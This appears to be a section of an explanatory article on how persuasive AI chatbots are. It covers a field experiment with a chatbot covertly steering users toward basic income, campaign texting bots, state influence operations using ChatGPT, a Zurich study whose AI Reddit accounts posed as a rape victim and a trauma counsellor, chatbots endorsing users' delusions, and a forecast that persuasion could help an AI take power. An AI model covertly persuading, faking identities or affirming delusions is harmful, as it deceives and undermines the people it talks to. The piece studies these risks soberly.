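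Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about jobs or money. The stealth chatbot could mention it at most once in a relevant session. A second model checked whether each mention sounded forced, and the app deleted forced mentions that came in a reply's closing paragraph. On the hidden-influence view, these mentions were manipulation only if they also exploited some weakness in how people decide, but the chatbot mostly gave short, ordinary arguments.

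The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the topic of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had, even though the team was paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested money-related questions on the home screen. By the end, basic income had come up at least once for 60% of the stealth group, but in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

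| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. The 1-point change in the hypothetical vote is not distinguishable from zero.

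### Why the effect was so small

Many people never heard the argument, but that seems to explain only a small part of why the stealth chatbot had less effect than the open conversation. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the chatbot reached. Reaching everybody would therefore have roughly doubled the average effect, to about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

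Most of the gap must come from what happened once the subject came up. A couple of sentences about basic income in a conversation about rent give someone much less to think about than a whole discussion of it. Having more of these conversations didn't make up for this. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views didn't move any further.

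Timing probably explains part of the tenfold gap too. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a stealth user might have last heard about basic income weeks before. The stealth effect was 0.099 among people whose chats offered an opening in the final 24 hours, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the final week. These people weren't chosen at random, so the difference may not be due to fading. But an effect did fade in a side experiment, in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. It fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks.

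Some users also noticed, and the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and people didn't use the app measurably less during the experiment, when they were being paid to use it. Still, the operator changed opinions only a tiny amount and made its customers somewhat less loyal.

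A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and users would notice either more easily. Velez and colleagues mention that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the prompt, while further training can make a model considerably more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information. But the payments and suggested questions probably gave the model more chances to persuade than ordinary use would, and views on a more divisive issue would probably have moved less.

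Another reason not to apply the result too widely is that this chatbot had to steer conversations towards a subject that users hadn't asked about. An assistant on an investment site doesn't need to do that, because its users came to choose a fund. The experiments with hidden objectives in shopping and personal advice are closer to the investment case, so the field experiment is a better guide to covert political persuasion than to a biased sales assistant.

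People rarely bring up politics with chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But a tiny share of a huge number of conversations can still involve many voters. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

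### Chatbots on the campaign trail

Campaigns can't wait for people to start a conversation with a chatbot, so they have begun using chatbots to text voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" explains why his team does this. A person usually writes the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies.

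Most of the effects don't survive outside the laboratory. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed.

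One vendor gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If 10% to 20% of the people who replied in Wisconsin had long conversations, that would be 1,000 to 2,000 people. If the chatbot moved them by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain 210 to 420 votes from 1.1 million people texted. This estimate is probably still too high, since the researchers chose basic income partly because it is an easy topic to persuade people on.

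The need to reach people also limits how much money AI saves. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of getting voters' attention. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is far smaller than the difference in cost between running a chatbot and employing a canvasser.

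*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective ads should have produced a late swing towards Republicans.

This is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots. An ad made with AI, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a voter's objections. So many other things also affect elections that an effect of a point or less would be invisible in the result. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe a meeting of researchers held days before the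 vote and say that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain.

### Covert influence operations

Governments and their contractors have fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups that used ChatGPT to try to covertly influence public opinion. It rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, as Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains.

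| OpenAI's report | Operation | Rating | Signs of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Five state-backed operations | None above 2 | Little spread beyond their own communities |
| June 2026 | Comments and cartoons about US technology policy, probably from China | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| August 2026 | A fake "expert community" promoted from Russia | Low end of 3 | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most of its Telegram channels |
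| October 2026 | A Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 | Its operators said news outlets had picked up false stories |

The June and August ratings come from OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The October rating comes from a secondhand account, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which describes the operation as the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

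Tadepalli calls these operations "hilariously" ineffective, but he relies on the ratings from the 2024 report. That description no longer fits all of them, though it is much less clear that persuasive AI writing explains the change. The Russian group in Latin America ran a fake research centre with real local employees who, as far as OpenAI could tell, didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be those employees' own research. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior.

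An Iranian operation in the same report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, depended more on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of them under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). The operators had to win over only a few editors, who read pitches as part of their job and whose attention is much easier to get than the public's.

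In an earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting the material probably mattered more for engagement than the use of AI. However, OpenAI can report only the operations that use its own models and that it detects, and the ratings measure how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### The Reddit experiment

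The most striking success outside the laboratory came from the least ethical study. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers didn't tell users that they were arguing with a machine or ask for their consent.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate similar arguments by GPT-4o, the model scored at about the 78th percentile. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people deciding whether to change their own minds may judge an argument differently from paid raters.

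The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People debating in good faith may have responded personally to made-up experiences. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch thinks the deception makes the trial more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion will probably lie as well. That is a fair point about the tactics, but the forum is unusually favourable to persuasion because its users have asked to hear opposing arguments and will read them. The researchers didn't have to win anyone's attention, whereas the campaign chatbots lost about 99% of their audience at that stage. The false identities and the arguments also appeared together, so it is hard to tell how much the lies added.

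### How well human techniques work

Psychologists have tested many techniques for getting people to agree to requests, and have mostly found modest effects. One technique is the "foot in the door", which means asking for a small favour before asking for a larger one. In several meta-analyses, the correlation between using this technique and getting agreement was about 0.15 to 0.17. If half of all people would agree overall, that means roughly 42% would agree without the technique and 58% with it.

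A correlation of 0.16 is equivalent to about 0.32 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for agreeing to requests and the second is for political opinions. But it suggests that a chatbot with someone's full attention has an effect of ordinary size.

In the "door in the face" technique, the persuader makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. When Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated a classic version of the experiment, 51% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 34% of those who heard only the smaller one. Feeley and colleagues (2012) combined earlier experiments and found that the technique made people more likely to say yes but had no statistically significant effect on whether they then did what was asked.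 Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that Gemini changed people's views more than their actions.

Flattery has a similar weakness. In Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies, ingratiating behaviour made people like the flatterer more but didn't reliably get the flatterer what they wanted.

Group pressure is stronger. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the length of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. Bond (2005) combined 125 such studies and found an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations. One chatbot can't produce a crowd, but an operator who runs hundreds of fake accounts can try to. Asch also found that people conformed far less when one other person disagreed with the group, so a friend who disagrees may be useful protection.

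The effects of human persuasion also shrink outside the laboratory. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in the US, such as canvassing and phone calls. Their best estimate was that contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found may therefore reflect how hard it is for either a person or a machine to persuade voters in everyday life.

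### Months of conversation

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to trust it in a way that participants in a short experiment don't. In weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no sign of an effect that grew over time. The stealth effect was larger among people who had trusted the app from the start than among those who hadn't (0.060 vs. 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their app was also a general assistant, not a companion chatbot designed for emotional attachment.

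The largest randomised study of emotional dependence on chatbots is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use a version of ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Voice seemed to help with loneliness at first, but that advantage faded among heavy users.

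People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. Heavy use might make people lonely, or lonely people might use a chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so we also can't tell how people would have fared without one. A chatbot could use someone's dependence to manipulate them, but the study didn't test whether dependent users were easier to persuade.

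Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. They found severe forms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was much higher for subjects such as relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time.

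The examples include a chatbot emphatically agreeing that people are persecuting a user, and one writing complete personal messages that users appear to have sent word for word. The model needn't have had any goal, and the user may have asked for these responses. Sharma and colleagues also measured a risk of harm, not harm itself. Even so, if a service handled 100 million conversations a day, one in a thousand would be 100,000 conversations.

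At such low rates, even a small share of false alarms can distort the estimate, as in the earlier detector calculation. The rise over time also has several possible explanations. Models may have become more agreeable, or people may have started bringing them more personal problems.

The most alarming evidence comes from reports of people whose delusions began or worsened during long exchanges with a chatbot. A transcript can show whether and when the chatbot endorsed a delusion and encouraged the person to act on it. Such transcripts, together with Sharma and colleagues' examples, are good evidence that models sometimes respond dangerously.

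Individual cases can't show how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, which is close to the usual estimates. Among 100 million chatbot users, about 25,000 would become ill each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have discussed their beliefs with one. Becoming ill may also lead someone to sleep less and chat more. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, following them from before any of them become ill.

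### The argument over present risk

Tadepalli accepts that models beat skilled human persuaders in experiments, but he objects that the experiments make persuasion too easy, because participants agree to pay attention and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Outside the laboratory, a canvasser has to stop someone from closing the door. As evidence, he cites the midterms, the influence operations and his own observation that fake accounts on social media don't seem to convince anyone.

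The last of these is the weakest, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice. Someone persuaded by a fake account would probably describe the opinion as their own. The eight-week experiment is much better evidence for his position, because it compared random groups and could detect a change that the participants were unaware of.

Simon also thinks that attention is the main obstacle, and that changing a view is even harder once someone has formed one. He distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, but both require getting someone's attention. A scammer who already has a victim talking has done that, however, and most of the political evidence is of little use for judging what happens next.

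Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include lying, building relationships, attracting attention and starting movements. By that definition, he places current models somewhere between an average person and an average professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to laboratory results. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), he adds that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models much more slowly than software engineers have, which would be odd if the models were already as good as professionals at most of the work.

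Linch and Tadepalli are fairly close on present abilities. They differ more in emphasis and in what they expect next. Linch thinks AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and that this could matter in many of the earliest ways an AI might take power from people. He thinks it would be enough for an AI to be, for example, substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, without any trick that hijacks the mind. He has since become somewhat less confident that such an AI will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

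His forecast goes well beyond the field evidence, which shows no trend towards stronger effects. But the sceptics' main argument could weaken even if models become no more persuasive. The difficulty of getting people's attention protects them when a chatbot has to interrupt them, as campaign texts do, but much less when they ask the chatbot whom to vote for or where to put their savings.
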